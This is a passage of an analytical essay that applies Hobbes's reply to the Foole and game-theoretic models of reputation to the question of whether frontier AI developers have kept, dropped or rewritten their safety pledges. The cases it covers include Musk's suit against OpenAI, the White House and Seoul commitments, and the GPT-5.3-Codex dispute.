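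Partners who know that a man sometimes double-crosses them might still be right to keep dealing with him. Suppose he double-crosses them one time in three and performs the rest of the time. A partner who always performs gains 1 when the man performs and loses 1 when he doesn't, for an average of a third of a point per covenant. That is worse than dealing with an honest man, but better than the 0 the partner would get from a boycott. The partner has even more reason to accept the occasional loss if a boycott would also draw other people into a cycle of punishment.

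A community of rational and well-informed people can exclude covenant-breakers, but their rationality alone does not guarantee that they will. Vanderschraaf credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with the core of this objection. Hobbes wanted to show that keeping covenants necessarily agrees with reason, but the repeated game shows only that it can. A Foole who lives among people who mostly break their word, or among people who keep theirs however others treat them, has no reason to behave as Hobbes recommends.

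Kavka and Skyrms also noticed that the threat can fail when people know there is a limit to how many covenants they will make. Suppose it is common knowledge that nobody will ever make more than a million. In the millionth round, cheaters would have no later covenants to be excluded from, so everyone would cheat. Everyone can foresee this, and nothing they do in the round before can change it, so they would cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. People seldom reason like this over a million steps, but the argument is stronger when the end is close and everyone can see it coming.

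### What happens when Fooles lie

The thresholds above assume that the whole community hears of a breach as soon as it is discovered. In Hobbes's state of nature, nobody is there to announce breaches to everyone, so people would have to rely on gossip. Vanderschraaf used computer simulations to test whether gossip is enough.

He started from a 1998 model by Gaylord and D'Andria. It has a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and anyone who walks off one side comes back on the other. The grid holds 1,750 people, who fill 70% of the cells. In each round, each person faces a random direction and steps forward if the next cell is empty. Two people who are face to face play the Covenant Game, with g = 1, c = 1 and l = 2. Half of the people are Humeans, who keep a blacklist of known cheats, boycott anyone on it, and swap lists with everyone they make a covenant with. The other half are Fooles, who double-cross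 everyone except people who have already double-crossed them.

Over 500 rounds, these naive Fooles' average total slowly fell while the Humeans' rose, because news of what the Fooles had done spread faster than they could find new victims.

Vanderschraaf then made the Fooles a little cleverer. They now double-crossed at random only a third of the time, and whenever they cheated a Humean, they added the victim's name to their own blacklist and passed it on. With everything else unchanged, the Fooles were ahead of the Humeans throughout all 500 rounds. Humeans who believed the false lists boycotted innocent victims, and so never learned from them who the real cheats were. The Fooles could pass for Humeans among the people they had not yet cheated.

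Vanderschraaf changed two things at once, so we cannot attribute the whole reversal to lying. When two naive Fooles meet, each loses 1 point. When two Fooles who double-cross a third of the time meet, each gains a third of a point on average, so they would probably have done better than the naive ones even if they had told the truth. A run with truthful Fooles who double-crossed only occasionally would have separated the two effects.

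He also ran longer simulations of 1,000 rounds, varying the number of Fooles and how often they cheated. The table gives some of the results for the same 70% occupancy.

| Share of Fooles | How often they double-cross | Do they lie about victims? | Who did better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Always | No | Fooles |
| 25% | One time in three | Yes | Fooles at first, then Humeans |
| 50% | One time in three | Yes | Fooles |
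| 75% | One time in three | Yes | Fooles, while Humeans lost steadily |
| 50% | Three times in four | Yes | Fooles until about round 600, then Humeans by a little |
| 90% | Three times in four | Yes | Fooles |

How well a Foole does depends largely on how many other Fooles there are. A minority of Fooles eventually falls behind, as Hobbes would expect, even when its members lie. Fooles in an evenly divided population also lose their advantage if they are too greedy. Where nearly everyone is a Foole, the Humeans lose even if all the gossip is true, because they have hardly anyone to cooperate with. Vanderschraaf does not claim much for models this simple, in which nobody changes strategy, arrives or leaves, but they are enough to show that gossip does not always protect honest people.

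Vanderschraaf's remedy is a reliable public record. He thinks reputation can give people enough reason to keep their promises in a clan whose members meet regularly, in a church with truthful ministers, or in a larger society with a trustworthy way of broadcasting news. This would partly explain why Hobbes needs a sovereign, since people without a government would lack such a record. But it might not justify the sovereign Hobbes wanted, because an institution can publish the names of cheats without having any power to punish them. Vanderschraaf's example is credit bureaus, which collect reports on who has paid, so lenders and merchants can deal with people whose credit is good and refuse the rest.

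The threat of exclusion still depends on people reporting honestly. Wolitzky describes research by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels on eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to post their ratings shortly after the buyer had posted his, especially when both ratings were bad. A buyer who expected a bad rating in return had a reason not to report a seller who cheated him. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings. A trader with a bad record can also leave such a market and come back under a new name, so exclusion never leaves him worse off than a newcomer.

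### The Invisible Foole

If a Foole is certain that nobody will ever catch him, q is zero and the threat of exclusion won't deter him, whatever his discount factor. Vanderschraaf calls him the Invisible Foole and gives him a version of the ring from Plato's *Republic*, which can make its owner invisible or make him look like someone else. The Invisible Foole makes covenants in other people's names and disappears when his turn comes to perform. A thief who shops with a stolen credit card number is in a fairly similar position.

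Vanderschraaf gives two replies, both appealing only to the Foole's interests. One is that the ring may stop working. Suppose the community forgives ordinary offenders who make amends, but never forgives anyone it discovers has used a ring. If discovery is likely enough in each round and the discount factor is high enough, the Foole does better not to use the ring. But this reply amounts to denying that q is really zero, and Vanderschraaf accepts that it may look like too easy a way to win the argument.

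The other reply assumes that the ring always hides the Invisible Foole's identity. Victims who cannot tell who cheated them may stop trusting anyone. Suppose that each time a person meets a cheat, there is some chance that he gives up on covenants altogether. He then breaks his covenants with later partners, and some of them give up too. If this goes on long enough, nobody keeps covenants any more, and the Foole has nobody left to exploit. The Foole can prevent this by behaving honestly.

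Vanderschraaf admits that the Foole has no particular reason to expect his neighbours to react so unforgivingly. The reply is also weak because it depends on the Foole's own breaches noticeably affecting how much people trust each other, and in a large community with other cheats, his breaches may have almost no effect.

### Large groups with a few bad members

In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), the economists Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky study what happens when a few members of a community, whom they call bad types, never cooperate, whatever the consequences. In their model, members are repeatedly paired at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody can recognise anybody else. Earlier researchers had shown that such a group can cooperate if everyone is rational and patient. Each person cooperates until he sees someone cheat and then cheats everyone he meets, much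 like the disillusioned victims of the Invisible Foole, so people stay honest for fear of starting a chain reaction.

The fear disappears when the group contains bad types and nobody knows exactly how many. In a large group, one more cheat hardly changes how much cooperation anyone receives, so a rational person can act like a bad type and lose almost nothing. Suppose that a very large group has a hundred bad members on average, and that a cheat's extra gain and his victim's loss are both 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula then limits the rational members' average payoff to about 0.08, however patient they are, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated.

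Smaller groups do better because they are less likely to contain a bad member. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that when each person has the same small chance of being bad, the best size for an anonymous group is roughly one divided by that chance. If one person in fifty is bad, people should deal in groups of about fifty, even though they give up some trade. Hobbes's confederations may have been about the right size for the threat of exclusion to work.

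People can usually recognise whom they are dealing with, but Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, find that this helps sustain cooperation less than one would think. If each pair of people meets often, they can cooperate with partners who have treated them well and need no help from the community. But in a large population a given pair may hardly ever meet again, so the threat of punishment has to come from third parties. If people learn only from watching how their partners act, they find out whether one person cooperated or cheated per round, and the number of rounds needed to keep track of everyone grows in proportion to the population. Punishment then comes too late to deter cheating, and cooperation collapses.

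Communication can make the threat of exclusion effective again. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, partners can exchange blacklists before they act, and the number of people who know about a breach can then nearly double each round. In a population of a million people who each expect about a thousand more rounds, monitoring everyone through actions alone would take roughly a million rounds, far more than anyone expects to play. Word of mouth could in principle reach everyone in twenty rounds, since doubling one person twenty times gives just over a million. Partners must also be able to identify who cheated, because knowing only that cheating is common is not enough.

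This result is consistent with Vanderschraaf's, in which lying Fooles did better than people who relied on blacklists, because the assumptions differ. Vanderschraaf gave his Humeans a simple rule, to believe whatever they heard, and let the Fooles exploit it. Sugaya and Wolitzky looked for any set of strategies that would work. The ones they found are much more complicated than swapping lists, and they make each person's payoff independent of whether the people he reports on are rewarded or punished, so he gains nothing by lying. Their bad types are also selfish rather than malicious, and use talk only to get others to cooperate with them. They say their results would be harder to prove for bad types who wanted to do as much harm as possible. So honest gossip can support exclusion in a very large population, but people have to arrange matters so that they don't benefit from lying.

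### Medieval merchants

The best-known historical evidence that exclusion worked in practice comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. A merchant who shipped goods overseas often had to trust an agent to sell them and send back the money, and the agent could easily cheat him. In a 1993 article that Wolitzky counts among the seminal works on the subject, the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and all refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member.

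Greif also offered a reason why a merchant would join a boycott on someone else's behalf, even if no rule made him guilty for refusing. An agent whom the other merchants will never hire again has little to lose by cheating once more. A merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a good name to keep him honest, so the merchant serves his own interest by hiring the agent with the good name. This is close to Hobbes's claim that a confederation which keeps a covenant-breaker has misjudged its own interests, and it adds a reason that Hobbes left out.

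Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, also economic historians, challenged this account in 2012. They reexamined the letters and argued that the evidence for collective boycotts was thin and that the traders did business with outsiders and took disputes to court. Greif has defended his reading. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the case cannot show that exclusion alone was enough, since an agent who feared a lawsuit had another reason to send back the money. Even on their view, traders could care about an agent's reputation when deciding whether to hire him. The dispute is over whether the traders acted together and whether they could have managed without the courts.

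Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast proposed a mixture of the two in a 1990 model of merchants at medieval fairs, which Vanderschraaf describes. A trader who thinks someone has cheated him can complain to a judge, who decides the case for a fee. A merchant whom the judge finds guilty must pay compensation or, in effect, lose the right to trade at the fair. The judge turns one man's complaint into a verdict that other merchants can act on, which gossip failed to do in Vanderschraaf's simulations. Hill later found that the merchants would keep cooperating as long as the judge's errors were rare enough.

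This is a model of how the fairs could have worked, so it is weaker evidence than a record of merchants whom judges actually turned away. But it fits Hobbes's argument well. Vanderschraaf compares appointing the judge to the first steps towards setting up a sovereign, except that the judge relies on the threat of shunning and needs no force of his own. The threat also depends on how much a merchant would lose by being shut out of the fair. One who could sell his cloth just as well in the next town might prefer to keep the money and go there.

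## Is an AI developer's safety pledge a covenant in Hobbes's sense?

Hobbes's reply to the Foole is about covenants, and he thought that many promises were not covenants. It is less clear that an AI developer who abandons a safety pledge had made a deal at all than it was in disputes between merchants at a medieval fair. If one merchant kept another's money, everyone could agree that the two had made a deal, and the judge only had to decide whether the first had broken it.

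### What a promise needs to become a covenant

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (*Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts* in a 2021 online edition with the original spelling), Hobbes writes that a covenant, like any contract, requires both sides to transfer a right. If only one side does, the transfer is a free gift, even when the giver hopes to gain friendship or "the reputation of Charity, or Magnanimity" by it.

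For Hobbes, whether a gift binds the giver depends on his words. Someone who says "I give you this, and you will have it tomorrow" has already given it away, but someone who says "tomorrow I will give it to you" still owns it, because he has only predicted what he will decide later. Hobbes calls the second a "bare promise" and says it is not obligatory. By this standard, a company that announces future safety measures, to nobody in particular and for nothing in return, has not obliged itself to take them.

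But other signs can make up for the missing words. Hobbes imagines a man who offers a prize to whoever wins a race. The prize is a gift and the offer is about the future, but the man still owes the winner the prize. If he didn't want people to take him at his word, "he should not have let them runne". Someone who makes a promise in return for a benefit he has already received also owes what he promised, since the other party would not have gone first without expecting something back.

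A covenant also needs someone to accept it. Hobbes says we cannot make covenants with animals, because they do not understand us, or with God unless someone who speaks for him accepts. Developers often address their pledges to humanity, which cannot accept them either, though a government might accept a pledge for its own citizens.

The table sorts four kinds of pledge along these lines. Its last column refers to the two cases Hobbes discusses in his reply to the Foole, one where the other party has already performed and one where some power can compel performance.

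| Pledge | Promisee | What the promisee gave | Can the developer change it alone? | Hobbes's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety framework | Nobody in particular | Nothing agreed | Yes | Neither |
| Commitments to governments | The governments | Perhaps a delay in regulating | Its own framework, but not the joint text | Prior performance, if the delay counts |
| Founding promises | Donors and staff | Money and work | Disputed | Prior performance |
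| A framework that the law requires | The state | Nothing, since the duty comes from the law | The framework, but not the duty to follow it | Power to compel |

### A company's own framework

In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what protections it will add if it finds them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the watchdog group The Midas Project, Gallagher objects that the companies both write these rules and judge whether they have followed them. If a dispute arises over what a framework requires, no independent body can settle it before the model goes on sale. Hobbes similarly described people in the state of nature as "judges of the justnesse of their own fears".

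The developer's safety framework looks like a bare promise, because nobody gives the developer anything in exchange for it. Customers pay for the model and investors pay for shares. The framework may make both more willing to pay, but Hobbes thought that a gift made in the hope of gaining a good reputation was still a gift, not a contract.

The developer can also rewrite its pledge. Anthropic's policy is in its third major version, and if a framework includes a clause allowing the company to amend it, even people who rely on it know that it could change. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a ruler is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him and so was free of it all along. Hobbes concludes that nobody who is bound only to himself is bound. A developer is in the same position if it has promised only itself that it will pause and can delete the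 promise.

Dropping a revisable safety pledge differs from breaking it. A company with a revisable framework has promised, at most, to follow the current version until it publishes a new one. It breaks that promise if it releases a model without the protections the current version requires, but not if it publicly removes the requirement first. Similarly, a bank cheats its savers if it refuses to pay the interest it advertised for last month. If it instead cuts its rate from next month, savers may dislike the change, but they can move their money.

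Notice is less useful to someone who cannot take back what he gave. If a researcher joined a company three years ago because it promised to pause when its models became too dangerous, he can resign when the company drops the promise, but he has already done the work. If the company owed him the pause, it would still owe it after dropping the pledge, because Hobbes holds that a covenant ends only when the promisor performs it or the promisee forgives it.

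Critics say that a pledge isn't worth calling a promise if the company has a right to revise it. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". The objection is strong because a promise to pause makes a difference only when the company has a reason to pause. Pausing is expensive then, so that is also when the company will most want to revise the pledge.

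There is a case for allowing revisions, though. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic gave in. But a company that can't change a rule may be tempted to misreport the facts, and outsiders will find a false test result harder to spot than a revised policy. A right to revise at least brings the change into the open, and Hobbes's reply depends on partners being able to see such changes and respond to them.

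When an AI developer uses a right it had reserved to revise a safety pledge, others learn less about it than Hobbes's confederates learn from a breach of covenant. The covenant-breaker shows that he will betray people who have already helped him, whereas the developer shows only that it will keep its revisable pledges until they become too burdensome. That should worry anyone relying on another such pledge, but a chip supplier with an enforceable contract learns little about whether the developer will pay its bill.

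If we treated Anthropic's pledge as a covenant, its two main reasons for dropping it would be weaker than they sound. These were that competitors had not stopped and that Anthropic doubted it could meet the higher requirements alone. Hobbes says that fear of the other side excuses someone from a mutual covenant only if it comes from something new, because "that which could not hinder a man from promising" should not hinder him from performing. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, so it would have to point to something it could not have expected, such as how few of them followed its example. If a covenant turns out to be impossible to keep, Hobbes says, the promisor still owes its value or, failing that, an honest effort to do as much as he can.

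### Commitments to governments

Governments can accept a promise, so companies' commitments to them come closer to being covenants. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security. At the Seoul summit in 2024, as Gallagher recounts, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024, including a promise to assess their models before releasing them.

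One can argue that the governments performed their side first by holding off on legislation. A government that might have passed a law in 2023 accepted promises instead, and the companies had more time to build and sell their models without such a law. Hobbes's text gives this argument some support, because he says that people can signal their agreement to a contract by their words, their silence, their actions, or "Forbearing an Action".

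But Hobbes adds that a sign must show clearly enough what the person wills, and inaction rarely does. Legislatures fail to pass laws for many reasons, including disagreement and lack of time. A government that could still regulate the next day had not given up its right to do so, and California and New York have both legislated since. The White House, which accepted the American commitments, was also in no position to make the trade, because it cannot promise that Congress will leave an industry alone. If officials had offered not to seek a law for three years in return for the companies testing their models, and had kept to it, the companies would have owed them the tests. Without an offer like that, the governments gave up nothing in return for the companies' promises.

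It also matters whether the companies made their promises to governments or to each other. A developer that blames its competitors can use Hobbes's excuse for not keeping its promise only if the signatories promised one another and no power stood over them all. If the developer promised a government, a rival's broken promise doesn't cancel its own.

Another weakness of the Seoul promise is that each company writes the document it promised to follow. A signatory with no framework has broken its promise, but one that replaces a demanding framework with a milder one and follows it can say that it has kept its word.

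### Musk's money and OpenAI's founding promises

Donors have a better claim to have performed first, since they have handed over money. The best-documented example is Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Musk and his co-founders set up OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would not be "organized for the private gain of any person". He gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reproduced by FindLaw. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property there, and Microsoft invested billions. Musk sued in 2024. On his account, he was in much the same position as Hobbes's captor, who has released his prisoner and is waiting for the ransom.

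The closest thing to a bargain came in September 2017, when Musk wrote to his co-founders during an argument over OpenAI's structure that he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Sam Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman gave a similar assurance. In private notes that November, Brockman wrote that if they were running a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk left the board in February 2018 but paid nearly $10 million more for office rent over the next three years.

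If there was a covenant in these emails, it covers the rent better than Musk's other contributions. OpenAI argued that Musk had given most of the money before he received the assurances. Hobbes says that a promise made in return for a benefit already received is binding, but his reason is that the giver would not have gone first without expecting the promise. Musk cannot have relied on emails from 2017 when he made his 2016 payments, so for those he has to rely on what the founders said when they started.

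OpenAI answered that the money was a free gift. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury it came with no conditions, so Musk had no charitable trust to enforce. The law she relied on makes a distinction close to Hobbes's. A gift to a charity creates a trust only if it is given for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes, and the charity must then use it for that specific purpose. Musk said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and stay open source. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on both sides to send the question to trial.

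Musk had given his money through intermediaries, including funds whose terms made contributions "unconditional and irrevocable", though the judge decided that this did not prevent him from suing. He had to argue about what his gifts had implied, whereas Microsoft and other backers made a contract with written terms. Fortune (2025) explains that these backers were unwilling to donate billions of dollars and wanted a financial return, so OpenAI created an entity that could sell them a share of future profits.

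OpenAI might also have said that Musk forgave the promise, but it is hard to see how he could have forgiven a breach whose extent he didn't know. Altman sent him the draft terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, and when the news came out he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new entity. Hobbes accepts silence as a sign of what someone wills. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap on investors' profits was or how much OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit.

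The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. He had already given up a claim for breach of an implied contract to pursue one for unjust enrichment instead. Just before the trial he also dropped his fraud claims, leaving two of the original 26 claims, according to Fortune (2026). Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims.

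The time limits, as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports them, were three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Since Musk sued in August 2024, he lost if the harm fell before August 2021 and August 2022 respectively, the dates given in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. He said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case to August 10, 2026, found that he had not yet filed a notice of appeal, and that the judge had not entered the separate judgment he had requested so that he could appeal at once. She had appointed a mediator, while antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims went on. (The appeal that International Business Times describes that summer belongs to another case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.)

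In Hobbes's terms, the case shows that a power to compel helps a promisee only if he can use it and does so in time. Musk argued that OpenAI changed so gradually that he could not have understood what was happening until 2023. The jury didn't accept this, but gradual change does make a breach hard to date. A promisee may have little to complain of after the first small change, and the time limit for suing may pass while he waits for the last.

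Most of the people whom OpenAI promised to benefit could not have sued. Until 1964, only the state's Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust in California. Courts have since allowed trustees and others with a special interest to sue. The judge counted Musk as one of them because he was a donor, but a member of the public who fears what OpenAI may build has no such interest.

### Staff who joined because of a pledge

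Employees give years of work rather than money, and it is harder to say what they give it in exchange for. The simplest view is that they work for their salaries. On that view, the employment contract sets out what each side owes, and if the pledge isn't in it, the company owes them nothing more once it has paid them.

Hobbes's example of a race for a prize suggests an answer on the employees' behalf. Suppose a company mentions its safety pledge in every job interview, and an engineer turns down another firm's offer of $100,000 a year more because of the pledge. If the company knows why she came and lets her start work, it is rather like the man who offers a prize and watches the runners set off. She has given up the higher salary in exchange for the pledge, and the company has accepted the benefit. The case would be weaker if the company had told her that the policy might change, or if she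 would have taken the job anyway.

Staff can also forgive a promise, which releases the developer from it. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it offered employees as well as investors a capped return. An employee who understood the change and accepted the return could hardly say afterwards that the change had wronged him. But OpenAI had offered nothing to someone who left the year before, after working for less than he could have earned elsewhere, in exchange for his claim, if he had one.

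### When the law requires a developer to follow its framework

Zhang and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Since January 2026, these developers have had to follow their frameworks whether or not anyone gave them something in return. A framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take when a model exceeds the company's thresholds. The state's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will also require developers to publish frameworks and carry them out.

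These laws create a power to compel performance, which is Hobbes's second case, but he thought the penalty must outweigh the gain from a breach, and this one may be too small. A fine of $1 million is about a thousandth of one per cent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. If the Attorney General caught and fined one violation in five, the average fine per violation would be $200,000. A developer could earn that back quickly by releasing a model a little earlier. The fine can still matter because a court that finds a violation tells every customer and investor about it, much as the judge at the medieval fair told the other merchants.

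Gallagher thinks the larger gap is that nothing prevents a company from weakening the framework it has to follow. Shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. Gallagher says the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. If so, Anthropic could drop its pause pledge the next month without changing anything the state could enforce. A company that faces fines for every departure from a document has an ordinary reason to put less in it, so calling this evasion would be too simple. But the law can then compel Anthropic to keep only the promises it chose to include in the compliance framework.

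A legislature could require stronger promises by specifying what a framework must contain. Gallagher wants minimum standards, and compares the companies now to a firm that writes the accounting rules for its own audit. The essay also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who has argued that the California law may be better for leaving the details open, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to know which rules are best.

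The European Union has gone somewhat further. In its Code of Practice, as Zhang and colleagues explain, it asks developers to define levels of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached, so a signatory has to plan for models it has not yet built. In return for signing, which is voluntary, developers may use the code to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers that refuse have to prove compliance some other way.

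## Which safety pledges have frontier developers broken, dropped or rewritten?

Developers made most of their safety pledges before any law required them, and no official body was responsible for checking whether developers kept them. Our evidence comes from academics, watchdog groups, journalists and the companies' own documents.

### How many promises have companies kept?

The fullest assessment of whether developers kept their pledges covers their commitments to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on whether they had done what they promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

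The eight commitments covered matters such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks, and reporting publicly on what models can do. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. For each question, a company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes, and nothing otherwise. Leaks and news reports did not count, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

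Silence therefore counts as failure, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public. This matters most for the worst result in the study, an average of 17% for protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Some of them may have had poor security, but a company with good security has a reason not to describe it to potential thieves. Others on the list largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them. A similar count in China would have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results.

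The scores can also be too high, because a company that described a practice in 2023 and quietly dropped it a year later would keep its point. They do not measure whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company that already paid outsiders to find bugs in its software could score a point by continuing to do so. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, either. The July 2023 signatories made their commitments only for models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one may have had no commitments to keep.

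The score measures how much the public could confirm of what companies promised, so it does not mean that they broke 47% of their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They may have scored well because they watch one another, as members of a small confederation would, but large companies also employ more people to write reports, which could explain the scores too.

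The promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The British government lists 20 signatories, four of which joined after the Seoul meeting. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and all 12 had signed. That leaves eight without one, including IBM, Mistral and Zhipu. Because they had promised to publish, it is fair to count not publishing as a failure.

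The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some cited competitors' actions. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts", and the institute adds that companies were backing away from these pledges even as they publicly called for a pause.

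According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies for the institute on 37 indicators, mostly from public material. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

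The grades are judgments, but anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. The index also shows that keeping promises is different from being careful. Anthropic got the best grade five months after dropping the industry's best-known pledge, and a company that had made no promises could have failed without breaking any.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

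In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. The promised amount was fixed because it excluded any chips OpenAI obtained later.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, as both of its leaders were leaving. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never got close to its 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Altman replied to Leike by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do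 on safety.

If the former staff are right, OpenAI broke this pledge. It ended the team that was supposed to use the computing power, and it has not published figures showing how much it provided. OpenAI might answer that it had three more years to supply the computing power and could still give it to other safety researchers. This is also the case in which people most clearly relied on a pledge, since a researcher who joined the team in 2023 had reason to expect the promised computing power.

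OpenAI's failure to provide this computing power did not affect its top score in Wang and colleagues' study, because the company had made the promise in its own announcement and not to the White House.

### Late documents from Google and xAI

Whether Google broke one of its White House commitments is disputed. The signatories had promised to publish a report with each significant new public model, covering its abilities, limits and safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on March 25, 2025. It published a short report, called a model card, about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April.

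Google explained that the first release was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises on openness. Google said it was keeping those promises.

Whether Google broke its promise depends on what counts as a release. Within days, anyone with a free account could use the model, and calling it experimental did not make it any safer for them. Google's defence would be convincing if only a few invited testers had been able to use it. I think Google broke the promise for a few weeks and then kept it, though a reader who thinks a company may test a product in public before documenting it will disagree.

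Musk's company xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but by the Paris summit it had produced only a draft framework, which applied to unspecified future models. In the draft, xAI said it planned to issue a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out that the deadline, May 10, 2025, had passed without one. xAI published a finished framework in August, but it does not seem to have explained the delay.

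xAI broke its pledge and then performed it about three months late. A creditor would probably forgive a delay like that. But a safety framework is supposed to govern the models that a company is building now, and xAI released Grok 4, a new flagship model, in July, while the finished framework was still overdue.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever other companies did. In April 2025 it added an exception. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements".

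It attached conditions to this. Before making a change, it would confirm that outside risks really had shifted, announce the change publicly, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

OpenAI rewrote the pledge before any rival gave it cause to use the exception, so it dropped the pledge, at least in part. The new version resembles Hobbes's rule that nobody has to perform first among people who will not follow. Its weakness is the condition about overall risk, because once one company has released a model that helps people make weapons, each further model of that kind adds less risk than the one before. The more dangerous the market becomes, the more easily each company can show that its own model adds little risk.

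### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. A few days later, The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken its own framework, and therefore California's new law, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards needed at that level against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

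OpenAI denied the accusation. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, and that its tests had not found this in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

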